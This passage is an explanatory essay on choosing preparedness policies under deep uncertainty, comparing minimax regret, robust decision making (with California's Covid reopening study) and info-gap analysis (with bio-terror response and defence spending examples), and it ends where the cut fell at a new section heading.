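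The limits *L* and *H* are also harder to defend here than in research on crime. Manski and Pepper combined several limits with crime data, so they could tell that at least one limit was wrong if no answer satisfied them all. No data can contradict a limit on what happens under a hazard nobody has named. A ministry could look back at outbreaks that its predecessors had failed to list, and estimate how much general measures helped compared with the stockpiles of the time. That would give *H* some basis if future surprises resemble past ones.

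Dominitz and Manski distinguish membership from probability. Probabilities describe which listed future is true, assuming that one of them is, whereas membership concerns what belongs on the list. A planner can also change one membership without changing the rest, while raising one probability means lowering others. They acknowledge that a membership could be read as the probability that a future is possible at all, but they do not adopt that reading because they want a method for planners who cannot form credible probabilities.

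The sceptic is right when there are two choices, no splitting and two futures whose losses are known. In the opening table, weighted minimax regret selects generic preparedness when the different hazard has at least 5/3 of the named hazard's membership, and expected value switches at the same ratio of probabilities. With more futures, the two approaches can favour different choices. If the doctor divides the memberships of 1, 1 and 0.4 by their total and treats the results as probabilities, the average probability of illness is 32.5%, which favours treatment, whereas weighted minimax regret favoured surveillance.

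No one can check a membership of 0.6 the way they can check a forecaster's 60% probabilities, by counting how often the events occur. Under weighted minimax regret, new evidence does not change the membership, because the planner commits in advance to a response for every result the data might show. Dominitz and Manski regard it as an open question whether real decision makers will find memberships useful, and they plan to ask some for their figures and study how they would use them. For now, the thresholds are easier to use than the memberships, because a ministry only has to judge whether its doubt about the list is above or below a stated level.

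### Putting a probability on what nobody can describe

Economists who study incomplete contracts, which do not provide for every eventuality, have faced the same problem. Dekel (1998) points out that assigning unforeseen events a probability of zero does not work. Firms sometimes prefer short contracts because the near future is easier to foresee, and events with zero probability could not explain that preference.

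Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, assign probabilities to payoffs instead. Two firms may be unable to describe a product that research has yet to create, but they may still be able to assign probabilities to its value and production cost. They can write a contract in those terms and fill in the physical details later. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives an example in which each firm reports a value or cost, the other may challenge the report, and fines make honest reporting more profitable. Under certain conditions, the firms do as well as if they had described every state in advance. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, responded with a model intended to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Maskin replied that their result depends on the firms being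 unable to rule out renegotiation and being indifferent to risk.

A ministry cannot fill in the details later, because it has to buy masks or vaccine before the hazard arrives. It could still borrow the idea of attaching probabilities to payoffs. If it had an average figure for the advantage of generic preparedness against an unlisted hazard, it could work out a break-even probability, as in the opening example. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast payoffs this way. Dominitz and Manski ask for a range, which is easier to supply than an average, but the top of that range can then determine how the ministry spends its money.

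## Robust decision making: reopening California during Covid-19

Minimax regret gives the ministry a single answer, and one extreme figure can determine it. Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) put off the choice until they have stress-tested the plans and tried to repair them.

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer models of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British fleet set sail, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Bankes later argued that analysts can still learn what follows from different assumptions by running a model many times, even if it is too weak to predict anything. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) turned this into a procedure in *Shaping the Next One Hundred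 Years*. They advised analysts to simulate hundreds to millions of futures, to prefer plans that do reasonably well in most of them over a plan that is ideal for one, and to let plans change as new information comes in. People propose the plans, and the computer searches for futures in which those plans fail.

In *Reopening California*, Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021) applied RDM to the question of how quickly American states should lift restrictions in early 2021, when vaccines had arrived but most people were not yet vaccinated. In a later dissertation, *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), Nascimento de Lima explained that uncertainty about immunity, variants and behaviour kept modellers from forecasting more than a few weeks ahead.

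### Framing the problem

An RDM study starts with an XLRM list, which sets out the uncertainties that decision-makers cannot control (X), the policy levers they can use (L), the relationships that connect both to the results (R), and the measures by which people judge those results (M).

The lever in California was the rule for tightening and relaxing restrictions. To leave the strictest tier of the state's plan, a county needed fewer than 7 new cases a day per 100,000 people and fewer than 8% of tests positive. On 1 February 2021, 99% of Californians lived in that tier. The researchers reduced rules of this kind to one number, the level of caution, *x*. If *p* is the share of people infected at the time, then

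restriction level = 1 + min(1000*xp*, 5)

Level 1 means no restrictions. Under level 6, schools, restaurants and non-essential businesses close, and everyone except essential workers must stay at home. With a caution of 1, the level rises by one for every 0.1% of the population infected. With a caution of 5, roughly equivalent to California's threshold of 7 cases, 0.1% infected is enough to trigger level 6. Restrictions end once vaccination reaches a set level.

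The team compared 78 plans. Some kept caution constant, at values from 0.5 to 24. Others reduced it either on a fixed date or smoothly as vaccination progressed.

For the relationships, the team used an epidemic model that divides people into five groups by age, health and type of work. People mix at home, at work, at school, in shops, during recreation and elsewhere, and restrictions change how much they mix in each setting. Closing schools, for example, reduces contacts at school and at work but increases them at home. The team fitted the model to California's deaths between March and December 2020.

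Six uncertainties were deep, in the sense that past data said little about them:

- how well vaccines prevented transmission
- how many people would accept a vaccine
- how fast vaccination would proceed
- how much more people would mix afterwards
- how long immunity would last
- how much the virus's transmissibility would change

The two main measures were deaths per 100,000 people and days under restrictions. Counting days requires only the assumption that restrictions do some harm, so the team did not have to put a dollar value on harms such as school closures. But a day at level 2 counts the same as a day at level 6, so a plan with fewer restricted days could still have harsher restrictions. The team therefore also estimated lost income, though it used days to decide which plans were dominated.

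### Twenty thousand futures

The model had 42 further inputs that past data could narrow down, such as death rates and the effect of earlier restrictions. The team drew 100 sets of values for these, all consistent with the state's record. For the six deep uncertainties, it drew 200 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each factor's range. Pairing every set with every combination gave 20,000 futures. Testing 78 plans in each future took 1.56 million simulations, which the team ran on a computing cluster at Argonne National Laboratory.

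In each future, the team measured every plan's regret against the best of the 78 plans, separately for deaths and for days under restrictions. This way, nobody had to decide how many days of restrictions are worth one life.

Each plan then had 20,000 regrets for deaths and 20,000 for days. Under minimax regret, plans would be compared by their largest regret. The researchers instead used the 75th percentile, the level that a plan's regret does not exceed in three-quarters of the futures. This prevents a few extreme futures from determining the result, but it also leaves out how large the regrets are in the worst quarter. That may be tolerable when comparing ways to reopen schools and restaurants, but it is much harder to defend for a ministry whose purpose is to prepare for rare disasters.

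### Why constant caution did badly

The table shows the 75th-percentile regrets for some of the plans. The plan with a constant caution of 6 was the baseline, because it was close to California's original rule.

| Plan | Regret in deaths per 100,000 | Regret in days of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 24 | 0 | 252 |
| Constant 12 | 4 | 247 |
| Constant 6 (baseline) | 12 | 238 |
| Constant 3 | 28 | 209 |
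| Constant 0.5 | 93 | 73 |
| 24, cut to 12 on 10 March 2021 | 4 | 229 |
| 24, cut to 2.4 on 4 July 2021 | 9 | 213 |
| 12, cut to 6 on 4 July 2021 | 6 | 240 |
| 6, cut to 3 on 10 March 2021 | 24 | 211 |

The baseline's 12 deaths per 100,000 come to roughly 4,700 in a state of about 39 million people. Starting caution at 24 and cutting it to a tenth on 4 July led to 3 fewer deaths per 100,000 and 25 fewer days of closure, so people would prefer it to the baseline whether they cared mostly about deaths or mostly about closures. The team found that other plans beat those with constant caution on both measures, unless the constant plan was the strictest of all or among the most relaxed. Simply relaxing the baseline earlier was no improvement, because halving its caution on 10 March meant 27 fewer days of closure but doubled the regret in deaths.

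This is because older and sicker people were vaccinated first, so the average infection became less likely to kill over time, and each day of restrictions saved fewer lives. A constant rule is therefore either too lax at the start or too strict at the end.

"Dominated" has a weaker meaning here than in decision theory, where the better choice must do at least as well in every future. The researchers compared two summary figures, so the dominating plan may still have done worse in some of the 20,000 futures. They also allowed a margin of 1%, so they counted the plan that starts at 12 and drops to 6 in July as dominating the baseline, though its regret in days is slightly higher. Using other percentiles changed the ranking, but the plans with constant caution remained dominated.

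In *Reopening Under Uncertainty*, Nascimento de Lima, Vardavas and colleagues (2022) used the results to advise other states to start strictly, relax gradually as vaccination progressed, and lift cheap measures such as masks last. The figures give mixed support for gradual change. The plan that dropped from 24 to 2.4 in a single step had lower regret in both deaths and days than one of the plans that started at 24 and relaxed smoothly with vaccination, which had a regret of 10 deaths and 222 days.

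California linked its own thresholds to vaccination on 4 March 2021, before Nascimento de Lima and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 28 April. The study supports the structure of the state's new plan, but it is not an example of RDM changing a government's policy.

### Finding the conditions that defeat a plan

The next step in RDM is scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the database of runs for a few simple conditions that separate futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds. The main California article reports no such search, because the researchers used only the tools they needed to show that some plans were dominated. They did name conditions that raised deaths under every plan, such as more transmissible variants, short-lived immunity and low vaccination, but these do not show where one plan fails and another would have worked.

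An earlier RAND project shows the full sequence. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California, drew up a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, counting it as a failure in any future where its total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in nearly 120 of them. Three of six uncertain factors explained the failures, and the plan was in trouble only if all three occurred: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

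RAND then tested a version of the plan that kept the early investments but added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between expected supply and demand exceeded a set limit. Failures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water at the start reduced them to 25, and the agency chose that version. Making every proposed improvement immediately would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out, a trade-off that RDM does not resolve.

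A water agency can define failure by its own costs, but the many users of a river may each define it differently. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems* (Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to the Upper Colorado River, where a drought that harms some users may spare others. A health ministry has the same difficulty if hospitals, schools and the treasury disagree about what counts as failure.

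### Signposts and triggers

The five-year review is an example of an adaptive plan. *Decision making under deep uncertainty for pandemic policy planning* (Hadjisotiriou, Marchau and colleagues, 2023) defines signposts as what planners should monitor, and triggers as the values at which they should act. The water agency's signpost was the gap between supply and demand. For California's reopening, the signposts were the share of people infected and, in some plans, the share vaccinated. Officials choose the response in advance so they do not have to invent one during a crisis.

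Hadjisotiriou and colleagues concede that there is no hard evidence yet that such methods work well for pandemics. They point to the contrast between South Korea, which monitored the epidemic in real time and had contingency plans ready, and the United States, which relied mainly on forecasts. Both countries found their first cases on the same day, but by March 2023 South Korea had recorded 665 deaths per million people and the United States 3,437. The countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much about planning methods.

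A signpost is useful only if it leaves time to act. Water shortages develop over years, but a respiratory virus can spread widely within weeks, which is less time than it takes to build a vaccine factory. Disease surveillance is valuable partly because it provides the signpost, but the plan must already include a way to respond quickly.

### What RDM would ask of a preparedness budget

RDM has been used on a budget of this type before. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the mix of munitions in a defence budget, where planners also have to buy stocks before they know what they will need them for.

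The health ministry's levers would be how much to spend on surveillance, masks, adaptable factories and each named stockpile. The uncertainties would include which hazard arrives, how fast it spreads, how long it goes unnoticed and how well each measure works against it. The ministry would also need a model linking the levers and uncertainties to deaths and costs, and a definition of failure.

Suppose that either hazard in the opening example would cost $100 billion if the ministry did nothing. Let the specific bet prevent *b*% of the loss from the named hazard and nothing from any other. Let generic preparedness prevent *g*% of the loss from the named hazard and *h*% of the loss from a different one. If the ministry counts a regret above $20 billion as failure, the conditions are:

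- Generic preparedness fails if the named hazard arrives and *b* exceeds *g* by more than 20.
- The specific bet fails if a different hazard arrives and *h* is above 20.
- The specific bet also fails if the named hazard arrives and *g* exceeds *b* by more than 20, for instance because the virus has changed and the stockpiled vaccine no longer works.

The original table has *b* at 90, *g* at 40 and *h* at 30, so each choice fails in one column. The table gives only one loss for each pairing, so it cannot show a stockpile that fails against its own target. An RDM study would vary *b*, *g* and *h* along with everything else, then look for a mix of spending that avoids most of the failures. Generic preparedness might, for example, fail mainly when masks run out before the factories can make more. The ministry could then enlarge the mask stock and run the test again.

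The definition of failure can change the decision. If *h* is only 10, the specific bet passes the regret test against a different hazard because generic preparedness would also have achieved little, but the country would still lose at least $90 billion. A ministry that also set an absolute limit on losses would see that neither option is good enough and that it needs a third.

### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

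The water plan failed in nearly 60% of the simulated futures. This would mean a 60% chance of failure only if every simulated future were equally likely. The percentage depends on the range analysts chose for each factor and how they sampled within it.

In the ministry's example, the choice can depend on how many simulated futures contain the named hazard. Suppose an analyst simulates many futures, each with either the named hazard or a different one, and applies the 75th-percentile rule to the regrets in the opening table. If the named hazard appears in fewer than a quarter of the futures, generic preparedness has a 75th-percentile regret of zero and the bet has one of $30 billion, so generic preparedness wins. Once the share passes a quarter, the figure for generic preparedness rises to $50 billion and the bet wins. The analyst hasn't stated a probability, but the share of futures with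 each hazard has the same effect as one. Under minimax regret, the bet wins in both cases, provided that the sample contains both hazards.

Quinn and colleagues examined this problem in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (2020). Analysts often call a study "scenario-neutral" if it assigns no likelihoods, but such studies still make assumptions about each factor's range and whether the factors are independent. Quinn and colleagues compared three framings of water scarcity in the Upper Colorado basin, based on the historical record, on climate change and on evidence of the distant past. The DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) summarises the result as a sign that exploratory analyses "may not be so neutral after all".

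The same objection applies to the California study. Standard Latin hypercube sampling treats the factors as independent, but people who refuse a vaccine may also resume mixing sooner. Widening the range for transmissibility would have added more dangerous futures and could have changed every percentile in the table.

The usual reply is that treating all futures equally is only a starting point. Analysts first find the conditions under which a plan fails, then ask the people involved how likely those conditions are. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues did this for a plan to limit pollution during economic growth, which relaxed its targets if they became too expensive. The plan had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. A stricter plan did better in those 51, but was worth choosing only if each of them was nearly ten times as likely as each of the remaining futures. The 51 futures would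 then have a combined probability of about 18%, a figure people can debate openly.

RAND's 2007 study of terrorism insurance went further by making the disputed likelihood of a large attack one axis of a chart. The US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. Of 17 uncertain factors, two mattered most to whether renewal would save taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. Lempert and colleagues report that two government agencies had found the guarantee costly because they assumed this share would be zero, but almost any other assumption reversed that finding.

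These replies work for a study that reports the conditions under which a plan fails, because whether a water plan can survive 10% less rain does not depend on how many dry futures the analyst simulated. A percentile or success rate changes with that number, so a ministry that ranks its options by such a figure should repeat the ranking with different samples. If generic preparedness ranks first only when the named hazard occurs in fewer than a quarter of the futures, the ministry must again judge how probable that hazard is, as it did with the break-even figure of 37.5%.

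### Mechanisms that nobody modelled

Running the California model more times could not show the effects of mechanisms it left out. The model had no limit on hospital beds and no travellers bringing in the virus from other states. Infections could never fall to zero, so it could not represent what New Zealand had achieved. People in the model also did not become more careful on their own when cases rose, and Nascimento de Lima and colleagues acknowledge that such reactions might dominate the results. They attribute their main finding to the model's structure rather than to anything particular to California. That makes the finding easier to apply elsewhere, but all 20,000 futures shared that structure, so the stress test did not test the structure itself.

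Lempert and colleagues encountered an extreme case when they considered using International Futures, a large and widely used model of the world economy and population. Its equations assume that markets keep working throughout the century. No setting of its inputs produces a collapse of institutions, so nobody can use it to find policies that would prevent one.

Lempert and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by asking RAND experts for surprises that might make their pollution plan fail. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic and future generations who live in virtual worlds and no longer care about nature. Each required changing the model. The plan held up fairly well. With the breakthrough included, switching plans would be justified if each future in which the plan failed were only about five times as likely as each of the others, which would give the failures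 a combined probability of about 12%. Lempert and colleagues accept that with more time the experts could probably have found a surprise that made the plan fail.

Another remedy is to use several models. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 reopening strategies at the county level in the face of uncertainty*, asked several teams to evaluate the reopening of a medium-sized American county. The consensus of 17 models was that a second outbreak would follow within six months unless schools and non-essential workplaces stayed closed. Agreement among 17 teams' models is more reassuring than agreement among 17 runs of one model, though all the teams could leave out the same factor.

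The most useful way to prepare for hazards that nobody has listed is probably to describe hazards by their traits instead of their names. A ministry could simulate pathogens with any combination of transmissibility, severity, incubation period and resistance to existing drugs. A virus that nobody has imagined might then be close to one of the simulated futures. The 2003 book recommends a range of futures wide enough that one of them resembles whatever happens. RDM can therefore help prepare for an unlisted hazard, as long as the hazard does its damage through variables that the model already contains. A model of human infection, for example, would not help prepare for a crop disease.

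### Cost and scale

*A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 software tools and 28 guides for RDM and related methods. None of the tools requires advanced programming, and three can support every stage of an analysis. But studies often need hundreds of thousands or millions of model runs, and the main tools rely on Python, which is slow for very large jobs. None of the 16 tools has built-in support for storing the results efficiently.

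The number of possible plans grows even faster than the number of futures. In an example from Schlumberger and colleagues, 12 decisions with ten possible values each make a trillion combinations. A ministry dividing its money among surveillance and a dozen stockpiles would face a problem of about that size. It would need a search algorithm to find promising ways to divide the money, and could not be certain that it had found the best one.

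Governments have been slow to adopt these methods. Most of the sector-specific guidance concerns water and flood protection, and Schlumberger and colleagues list healthcare among the fields that still need guidance of their own. Computing need not be the main obstacle for a health ministry, since the water agency found what was wrong with its plan by testing it against only 200 futures. But the agency's planners already understood how rain becomes drinking water. A ministry would first have to build a model that covers several kinds of hazard and estimates how well masks, surveillance and adaptable factories work against each.

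## Info-gap analysis: responding to a biological attack

An info-gap analysis takes far less computing than an RDM study, because the analyst starts from one best estimate and works outwards from it instead of simulating thousands of futures. The method comes from mechanical engineering, and *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) introduces it with the example of a beam. An engineer has estimated the load on the beam and knows how much bending would break it, but does not know how far the real load will differ from the estimate. The beam's robustness is the load per metre beyond the estimate that it can carry without breaking.

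*An Info-Gap Approach to Policy Selection for Bio-terror Response* (Yoffe and Ben-Haim, 2006) applies the same reasoning to public health. If a pathogen were deliberately released, officials would have to choose an intervention using an epidemic model whose infection rate might be badly wrong. Yoffe and Ben-Haim set a tolerable number of cases and calculated each intervention's robustness to errors in that rate. Ben-Haim reworked the problem for a lecture, *Epidemiology with Uncertainty* (2023), in which he counts deaths instead of cases and treats the number of people still susceptible to infection as the uncertain quantity. This makes the calculation simple enough to do by hand.

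### Model, requirement and nested sets

The analyst must supply a system model, which predicts the outcome of each choice, and a required outcome, which separates success from failure. In the lecture, the requirement is a limit, *K*, on the number of deaths. The analyst must also describe how reality might depart from the best estimate, which is the distinctive part of the method.

Let *S̃*(*t*) be the estimated number of susceptible people at time *t*, and *S*(*t*) the true number. For any fraction *h*, the set *U*(*h*) contains every course of events in which the estimate is wrong by no more than *h*:

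*U*(*h*) = { *S* : |*S*(*t*) − *S̃*(*t*)| / *S̃*(*t*) ≤ *h* }

When *h* is 0, the set contains only the estimate. The sets widen as *h* grows, and each contains all the sets for smaller values of *h*. The analyst does not know how wrong the estimate is and puts no upper limit on *h*.

The robustness of a policy *q* is the largest *h* at which the policy is still certain to meet the requirement. If *N*(*q*, *S*) is the number of deaths, then

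*ĥ*(*q*, *K*) = max { *h* : max over *S* in *U*(*h*) of *N*(*q*, *S*) ≤ *K* }

For each *h*, the analyst finds the highest death toll in the set, then raises *h* until that toll reaches *K*. Ben-Haim recommends the most robust policy. He calls this robust satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best one.

### From an epidemic to a robustness figure

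The lecture uses a standard epidemic model with *S* susceptible people and *I* infected ones. Infected people leave the second group when they recover or die:

d*S*/d*t* = −*γSI*

d*I*/d*t* = *γSI* − *ρI*

Here *γ* is the infection rate and *ρ* the removal rate. Ben-Haim approximates the solution with a curve in which the number of susceptible people falls by *g* over the whole epidemic, so *g* is the number of further infections. If *I*(0) people are infected at the start and a fraction *D* of all infected people die, the expected number of deaths is

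*N* = [*I*(0) + *g*]*D*

A policy works by changing these quantities. The options in the lecture include vaccinating everyone, tracing and vaccinating the contacts of infected people, quarantine, surveillance and travel restrictions.

If the number of further infections turns out to be higher than estimated by a fraction *h*, there will be *hgD* more deaths. Setting the total equal to the limit gives the robustness:

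*ĥ*(*q*, *K*) = (*K* − *N*)/(*gD*)

If *K* is below *N*, the robustness is zero, because the policy would miss the requirement even if the estimate were right.

Suppose 1,000 people are infected at the start, the model predicts 1,000 more infections, and 30% of infected people die. The expected toll is 600. A government that insists on no more than 600 deaths has no margin for error, because any infections beyond the prediction could break the limit. Every 30 extra deaths it will tolerate adds 10 percentage points of robustness, so a limit of 750 leaves room for a 50% error in the predicted number of new infections. In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim mentions that this trade-off is sometimes called the pessimist's theorem.

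Ben-Haim emphasizes that predicted outcomes have zero robustness. This alone is no reason to avoid the policy with the best prediction, because every other policy's prediction also has zero robustness. The choice depends on how quickly each policy gains robustness as the limit loosens.

### Where two robustness curves cross

The lecture compares a new, high-technology intervention with a familiar one. The table gives Ben-Haim's figures, with robustness calculated for three possible limits.

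| | New intervention | Familiar intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at the start | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Expected further infections | 1,000 | 800 |
| Expected deaths | 600 | 630 |
| Robustness if the limit is 650 deaths | 17% | 8% |
| Robustness if the limit is 750 deaths | 50% | 50% |
| Robustness if the limit is 900 deaths | 100% | 113% |

The new intervention has the lower expected death toll, so an official who trusted the model would choose it. But its toll also depends more heavily on the uncertain number of further infections, so its robustness rises more slowly as the limit on acceptable deaths increases. The new intervention is more robust when the limit is below 750 deaths, where the two robustness curves cross, and the familiar one is more robust when the limit is higher.

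Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal, and Yoffe and Ben-Haim's 2006 study includes a theorem about when it happens. The more demanding official ends up with the less familiar intervention because current methods are bound to fail by that official's standard, so there is nothing to lose by trying a new one. A less demanding official, for whom current methods are good enough, has no need to gamble.

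The government therefore has to state how many deaths it would tolerate, which few ministers would want to do. They could instead start from the crossing point, as with the break-even probability, and decide only whether the number they would tolerate is above or below 750.

Uncertainty can also help, because an error in an estimate can make the outcome much better than expected. Opportuneness is the smallest error that makes this possible, though not certain, so a lower figure is better. Deaths could fall to 540 if the estimate of further infections were 20% too high for the new intervention, or 37.5% too high for the familiar one. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between equally robust options. If the limit were exactly 750 deaths, the two interventions would be equally robust, and the new one would be preferred for its lower opportuneness figure.

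### What the analyst counts as error

The reversal depends on which numbers the analyst treats as uncertain. In the lecture, only the number of further infections is uncertain, and the number of people infected at the start is known exactly. After a covert release, however, officials might know very little about how many people had been exposed. If both numbers could be wrong by the same percentage, robustness would be (*K* − *N*)/*N*, and the curves would never cross, because the new intervention would be more robust at every limit above 600. With a limit of 900 deaths, for example, the new intervention would tolerate an error of 50% and the familiar one 43%.

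The figures also don't represent the new intervention's unfamiliarity. Ben-Haim applies the same *h* to both interventions, and the new one gains robustness more slowly only because the model predicts more subsequent infections under it. If an analyst thought that predictions for the new intervention could be twice as wrong as those for the other, the curves would cross at 650 deaths instead of 750.

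The formula also assumes that the estimate of the susceptible population is wrong by the same percentage throughout the epidemic. The set *U*(*h*) is wider because it includes errors that change over time. Suppose the model predicts that 100,000 people will escape infection. If it is wrong about 1% of them, there will be 1,000 more infections, which doubles the number of further infections under the new intervention. With a 1% error, the formula adds only 10 infections.

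The analyst must therefore supply both the estimate and the way the sets widen. An engineer can often measure how loads vary along a beam, and Ben-Haim shows how such knowledge changes the calculated robustness. For an attack that has never happened, the analyst would have to choose the shape of the sets largely by judgement.

### Choosing between general and specialised forces

Defence planners face a problem like the health ministry's, because they must decide how much to spend on forces that do well in some conflicts and fail in others. In *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2015) divide defence spending into precision forces, which rely on satellites and guided weapons, and large traditional forces. They assume that precision forces keep losses lower than traditional forces do in most attacks, but are more likely to fail catastrophically,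 especially against a massive invasion.

The analysis starts from best estimates of the probability of an attack within a decade and of the damage it would do, both of which depend on spending. It then considers increasingly large fractional errors in either estimate. Expected welfare must stay within a set amount of the maximum achievable under the best estimates. The table shows the most robust way to spend national income for four such amounts, each expressed as an equivalent loss of consumption.

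| Largest acceptable loss | Precision forces | Traditional forces | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 39% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 22.1% | 107% |

As the government seeks more robustness, total spending rises from 8.4% of national income to 33.5%, and the share that goes to traditional forces rises from 45% to 66%. If the best estimates turned out to be right, the plan in the second row would have reduced expected welfare by the equivalent of only 0.5% of consumption, compared with 12.8% for the plan in the last row.

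A health ministry with a fixed budget cannot quadruple its spending, so only the change in the mix is relevant to it. The mix shifts towards whatever prevents the most extreme damage, which need not be generic preparedness. If only a particular vaccine would stop the worst outbreak, the same reasoning would favour spending more on that vaccine. Ben-Gad and colleagues assumed that traditional forces have the advantage, and their result follows from that assumption.

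Their historical example shows how hard it is to know which spending has this advantage. They compare the precision forces with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border in the 1930s. The line was supposed to keep French casualties low, and most of its forts held, but German armour went round it through the Ardennes. They suggest that the mobile armoured force advocated by Charles de Gaulle might have been more robust. Yet the mobile force was the newer and less tested idea, and the fortifications were closer to what most people would call traditional. A planner in 1930 would have had to guess which of the two would fail catastrophically.

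*How Much Specialization?* (Ben-Haim, 2024) proves two more general results about the composition of a military force. A composition is "robust dominant" over another if it assures adequate effectiveness over a wider range of uncertainty. The first result is a sufficient condition for one composition to be robust dominant when both have the same predicted effectiveness. The second is that when one composition has lower predicted effectiveness but is also less uncertain, neither is robust dominant, and each is preferable for a certain range of requirements.

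The health ministry's choice could easily take this second form. Suppose the ministry expects the specific bet to prevent $60 billion of losses, with one unit of error equal to $30 billion. It expects generic preparedness to prevent $40 billion, with a unit of $10 billion. If it needs to prevent at least $35 billion of losses, the bet can withstand 0.83 units of error and generic preparedness only 0.5. If it needs to prevent only $20 billion, generic preparedness can withstand 2 units and the bet 1.33. The preference switches at a requirement of $30 billion, where both options can withstand one unit of error.

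Generic preparedness is therefore preferable when the requirement is modest, provided its effects are less uncertain. This assumption is plausible across a range of known diseases, but harder to establish for a hazard nobody has described.

### Whether info-gap analysis is maximin

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, began a campaign against info-gap analysis at the end of 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) disputed Ben-Haim's claim that the method differs radically from every earlier theory of decisions under uncertainty, proving that info-gap analysis is a special case of maximin.

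In the proof, the planner chooses a policy and a margin of error *h* together. The planner scores *h* if the policy meets the requirement even under the worst course of events within that margin, and zero otherwise. The maximin choice is the combination with the highest score, which is the most robust policy paired with its robustness.

In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim answered that the two methods suit analysts with different information. An analyst who can plausibly describe the worst case should find out how bad it would be and try to reduce the damage. If the analyst cannot say how wrong the model might be, they can still work out how much error a plan would tolerate. Ben-Haim added that the two methods sometimes, but not always, recommend the same policy.

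Both men have a point, as the two interventions show. Deaths could reach 600 + 300*h* under the new intervention and 630 + 240*h* under the familiar one. An analyst using maximin on deaths needs an upper limit on the error, *h*. If the error cannot exceed 30%, the worst-case death tolls are 690 and 702, and maximin selects the new intervention. If the error could be as high as 80%, they are 840 and 822, and maximin selects the familiar one. An info-gap analyst uses the same two formulas, but starts from a tolerable number of deaths and finds the largest error at which each intervention stays within it.

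The methods therefore disagree only when the two starting numbers fall on different sides of the crossing point. With errors of up to 30% and a limit of 800 deaths, maximin selects the new intervention and info-gap analysis selects the familiar one, although either intervention would be certain to keep deaths within the limit. Sniedovich's theorem refutes the claim that info-gap analysis is radically new, but it gives a ministry no reason to avoid the method if the ministry finds it easier to say how many deaths it would tolerate than how wrong its model might be.

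### Starting from a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other, more serious objection is that info-gap robustness is only the size of the largest safe region around the estimate, so whatever happens outside that region has no effect on it. Suppose one plan fails only when the error is between 51% and 55%, while another works up to 60% and fails at every larger error. The second plan is more robust by Ben-Haim's definition, even if errors of several hundred per cent are quite possible.

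This would be a minor flaw if the estimate were good, but Ben-Haim designed the method for severe uncertainty. In his *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich argues that an analysis built around what may be a wild guess can be no more reliable than the guess. In *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, he also points out that mathematicians have used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", since at least 1962. They use it to study small disturbances around a known value.

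Ben-Haim replied that using a model does not make the analysis local. A plan with small robustness deserves confidence only if the truth is close to the model, but a plan with large robustness deserves it over a wide range of deviations from the model. Analysts must judge for themselves what counts as large.

That last concession is a serious one, because the analyst can't judge whether a margin is large without some idea of how wrong the estimate could be, and Ben-Haim recommends the method precisely for cases where nobody knows this. A margin of 100% is large for the load on a bridge but may be small for the infection rate of an unstudied pathogen, since the first estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The problem is less serious when the analyst is comparing two plans and only has to rank their margins, but the ranking may then depend on a range of values around the estimate that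 is too small to matter.

Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust plan is often more likely to succeed, even if nobody has calculated the probability of success. In the simplest case, the outcome of keeping an existing method is certain. Keeping it is then sure to succeed if that outcome is good enough; otherwise it is sure to fail, and changing cannot be worse. He says this link between robustness and probability holds in many situations but not all. As evidence that favoring robustness works, he cites research on foraging animals and financial markets, where competition eliminates those who make bad bets. But animals and investors make such bets repeatedly, whereas a ministry preparing for a rare attack does not.

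*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011), an independent comparison, is more encouraging. It considers how many animals to test for dangerous infections when testing all of them costs too much. The paper solves this problem separately with info-gap analysis, Bayesian statistics and imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. The info-gap and imprecise-probability solutions were almost identical. The paper also proves that, under fairly general conditions, every info-gap solution is "maximal", meaning that no other choice has a higher expected value under every distribution in a suitable set.

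So the proof shows that an info-gap choice is not arbitrary as long as the truth lies somewhere in that set, but it does not apply when the truth lies outside it. Sniedovich still maintained his objections in a January 2022 review.

### When there is no best estimate

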